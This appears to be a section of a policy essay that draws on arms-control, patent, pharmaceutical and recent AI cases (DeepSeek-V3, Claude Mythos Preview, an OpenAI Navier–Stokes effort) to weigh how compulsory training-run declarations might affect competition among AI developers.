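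The way the exchanges ended suggests that relations between the two countries affected disclosure more than the reverse. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. President Putin complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while the United States was asking to inspect such sites. This is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that monitoring helps an enemy find targets. The United States stopped sending its twice-yearly data in March 2023 and most of its notifications in June.

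Russia said it would keep to the limits and continue to give notice of missile tests under a separate 1988 agreement. American officials reported that they could no longer confirm Russia was below the warhead limit, but they didn't think it had gone far above it. Losing the data therefore increased uncertainty without causing an immediate arms race, probably because the limits were still in place and satellites could still detect a large build-up.

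The treaty expired in February 2026, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year, but the two governments had not formally agreed to do so. Ten months is too short to judge the effect, since new missiles and submarines take years to build. Any build-up would also be hard to attribute to the loss of information, because the legal limits ended too.

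New START covered existing weapons and included little about research on future ones. A declaration of a planned training run would reveal more about what a rival might be able to do next.

### Earlier publication of patents

Studies of commercial research can compare thousands of projects, which makes it easier to separate the effect of disclosure from other factors. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 provided one of the best opportunities to study this effect. Before the Act took effect, the United States kept patent applications secret until it granted the patent. It then began publishing most applications after 18 months, starting with those filed in late November 2000.

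In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu estimate that the law made most American patents public about two years sooner. They compare these patents with European patents on the same inventions, because the law did not affect European patents. If only the American patents changed after 2000, earlier publication is the likely reason.

After the change, later inventors cited American patents more often and sooner. Patents in related but distant areas became more alike, while very similar patents became less alike. Applicants abandoned fewer applications. These results suggest that companies built on one another's ideas more and duplicated one another's work less.

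Disclosure also increased research spending. Companies in fields where patents took longer to be granted gained more from early publication, because secrecy there had lasted longer. After the law took effect, a company's research spending rose by 4% for each standard deviation of extra delay.

Jinhwan Kim and Kristen Valentine find in *The Innovation Consequences of Mandatory Patent Disclosures* (2021) that companies innovated more if patent disclosure law revealed more about their rivals, and less if it revealed more about themselves. A developer forced to declare its training runs might similarly invest less while its competitors invest more.

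A patent explains how an invention works, so it gives rivals more to build on than a declared compute figure would. It also gives the inventor a legal right to stop rivals from copying the invention, which pushes them to develop something different. A developer that declared its data methods would have no such protection, and might see more imitation than these studies found.

### News of a rival's failed drug

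Drug companies often test similar treatments at the same time, and news that one company's drug has failed reaches the others while their own trials are still running. In *Trials and Terminations* (2021), Joshua Krieger studied how they react by looking at projects before and after a competitor dropped a drug, with projects less closely related to the failed one as a comparison group.

A competitor's failure could encourage a drug company by leaving more of the market free, or discourage it by suggesting that the approach doesn't work. Krieger found that the discouraging effect was stronger. Companies became more than twice as likely to end a project when the failed drug had aimed at the same disease with the same technology.

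This supports the idea that a declared training run that produced no product could lead a competitor to cancel a similar run. But a failed drug trial usually comes with a reason, such as a lack of effect in patients. Competitors would probably react less to a declaration of compute and dates, because it would not include the reason no product followed.

Successful companies can attract rivals without revealing any technical details. Ding cites research by Heinle and colleagues (2025) showing that a company's short-term profit forecasts also suggest good long-term prospects, and that rivals invest more as a result. Rivals can therefore respond to commercial disclosure by imitating, duplicating less or withdrawing, depending on whether the news is good or bad. None of these studies measures whether companies took less care over safety.

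### DeepSeek's training cost

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which is very close to a training-run declaration. It states that the company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

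DeepSeek's reported figures are consistent with each other. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so pretraining took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP by the formula used to estimate a model's size. The reported chip-hours imply a utilisation of about 35% at the H800's 16-bit speed, although DeepSeek did much of the work in the faster 8-bit format. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, and concludes that DeepSeek's training still followed the usual scaling laws.

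Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a record for one company in one day, as investors reacted to DeepSeek's models. Many people took DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million to be the whole cost of catching up with American developers. "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" had said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, so the mistake did not come from a lack of disclosure.

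The timing also suggests that the cost figure alone did not cause the alarm, since it had already been public for a month. In January, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and its free app became very popular. Both events gave people a reason to notice the earlier figure.

DeepSeek-V3's cost surprised competitors less than it surprised investors. Dario Amodei wrote that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling about fourfold a year. According to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, he argued that DeepSeek-V3 was also behind the leading American models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve. He therefore thought a cost about one-eighth of theirs a year earlier would be "totally normal".

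Amodei supported this by disclosing, in his essay, details of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the programmer Simon Willison had not seen anywhere else. The model had cost "a few $10M's to train", and Anthropic had trained it nine to twelve months earlier without using a larger model. If it cost between $30 million and $50 million, that was five to nine times the cost of DeepSeek's. Amodei had reasons to play down his competitor's achievement, since he was also arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China.

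Some evidence suggests that the episode sped up the race. On the day of the crash, Sam Altman praised R1 and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its o3-mini model four days later, but Altman had already said on 17 January that it would come out in about two weeks. American technology companies also kept spending. In early February, Alphabet announced plans to invest about $75 billion in 2025, and Amazon about $100 billion. They had probably made most of these plans before the alarm, so the announcements mainly show that the companies did not spend less in response to a low declared cost.

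### Claude Mythos Preview

Competitors first learned about Anthropic's Claude Mythos through an accidental leak. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable document store. In the draft, Anthropic said it had finished training the model and described it as larger than its existing models and far ahead of any other at finding and exploiting software flaws.

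The official announcement came twelve days later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. It gave access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could fix their software.

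Anthropic published benchmark scores and prices, but no compute figure or training dates. For many unpatched flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash and promised to reveal the details later, which was in effect a sealed declaration. Some competitors learned much more than the public, since the launch partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

OpenAI's next moves look like a response at first.

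| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI starts a programme giving vetted security experts access to less restricted models |
| March | OpenAI reportedly finishes pretraining a model codenamed Spud |
| 26 March | The Mythos leak becomes public |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 14 April | OpenAI expands its programme and introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases Spud as GPT-5.5 |
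| 7 May | OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber |

SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) presented the new model as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) doesn't mention Mythos. It describes the expansion as preparation for OpenAI's own stronger models and as part of work already under way for years. GPT-5.4-Cyber was an adapted version of an existing model, so OpenAI might have been able to bring its launch forward by days or weeks, but it is unlikely to have started the whole effort within a week.

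GPT-5.5 is even less likely to have been a reaction. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* describes a memo in which OpenAI told staff that pretraining had finished and that it expected a strong model within "a few weeks". The memo came before the leak, and the release followed about a month later. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, notes that GPT-5.4 was only six weeks old and takes this as a sign of fierce competition. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had launched another model a week before. With releases this frequent, almost any disclosure will come shortly before a competitor's launch.

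Ding concludes that public records can't show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. Altman later called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing", which suggests he saw the warning partly as an advertisement for the model. If OpenAI did respond, it did so partly by giving more defenders access to AI tools. OpenAI continued this approach in May with *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). A rival's reaction to a warning can therefore make the public safer even if it also increases competition.

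### The Navier–Stokes rumour

The clearest case of an AI company reacting to news of a rival began with a partly wrong rumour. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had been training an unusually strong new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones that day. About 100 AI agents first solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an external force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of roughly 10,000 found a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after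 the first agents started.

OpenAI later realised that the rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. It believed that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it contacted them on 6 September to propose a joint announcement. It then learned that they had solved a different version of the Euler problem, with an external force. The rumour that led OpenAI to solve Navier–Stokes had overstated their result.

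The evidence that the news caused the response is unusually strong. OpenAI says the rumours inspired the effort, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI also credits the sudden improvement in its model, so it would probably have tried these problems eventually. The rumours seem to have determined when it tried, and perhaps how much it was willing to spend.

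How much else OpenAI knew is disputed. Buckmaster questioned whether it had pursued a line of research it learned about from the pair's work, some of which they had done with OpenAI's software. OpenAI says nobody on the project saw their work before it was public, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It published its account during this dispute, so it had a reason to emphasise how little the rumour had told it.

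The response was also cheap and quick compared with a new training run. Axios reports a cost in the "millions of dollars", against $700 million for the invented run in March. A company with a strong model can redirect spare chips within hours. It would be harder to match a competitor's planned training run that fast, unless the company already had its own run ready to start.

Both sides hurried. Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks making their AI-generated proofs readable, but instead released them in a form that Buckmaster apologised for. OpenAI's announcement followed 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI says it kept its usual safeguards throughout, so the known harm from the rush was poorly written mathematics. A similar rush to release a dangerous model could do much more harm.

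### Weighing the cases

In several of these cases, rivals and investors reacted more to results than to plans or costs. The United States paid little attention to the Soviet satellite announcement of 1955, and investors ignored DeepSeek's training cost until the company had a popular product. A declaration made before a training run might provoke a weaker reaction than developers fear. However, today's AI companies watch one another far more closely than the superpowers watched each other's satellite plans, and OpenAI acted on a rumour within a day.

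The fastest responses used work that was already well advanced, such as the American army's rocket and OpenAI's new model. Disclosure probably has its largest immediate effect on when a rival acts. It is less clear that it often causes a rival to start a programme it would not otherwise have started.

These cases are a biased sample, because people remember disclosures that came before a dramatic reaction. In July 2024 Meta reported that it had trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP on up to 16,000 H100 chips. That was more than ten times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, yet it caused no comparable alarm. A fair test would count every disclosure, including the many that rivals read and did nothing about. The patent and drug studies come much closer to this test, and they find moderate changes in spending and some cancelled projects rather than a race.

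Hindsight is also a problem. Einstein explained his motives after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and companies have commercial reasons to describe their actions as planned. American officials in 1957 had a Soviet boast, a satellite and very few photographs to judge from, and underestimating the Soviet Union could have been a disaster. Their belief in a missile gap is easier to recognise as an error now that the true numbers are known.

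None of these cases involves a company that was legally required to declare its training runs. DeepSeek, Meta and Anthropic chose most of what they published, and New START covered weapons under agreed limits. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that rivals respond to news, and often misread it, than of how rivals would respond to regular compulsory reports.
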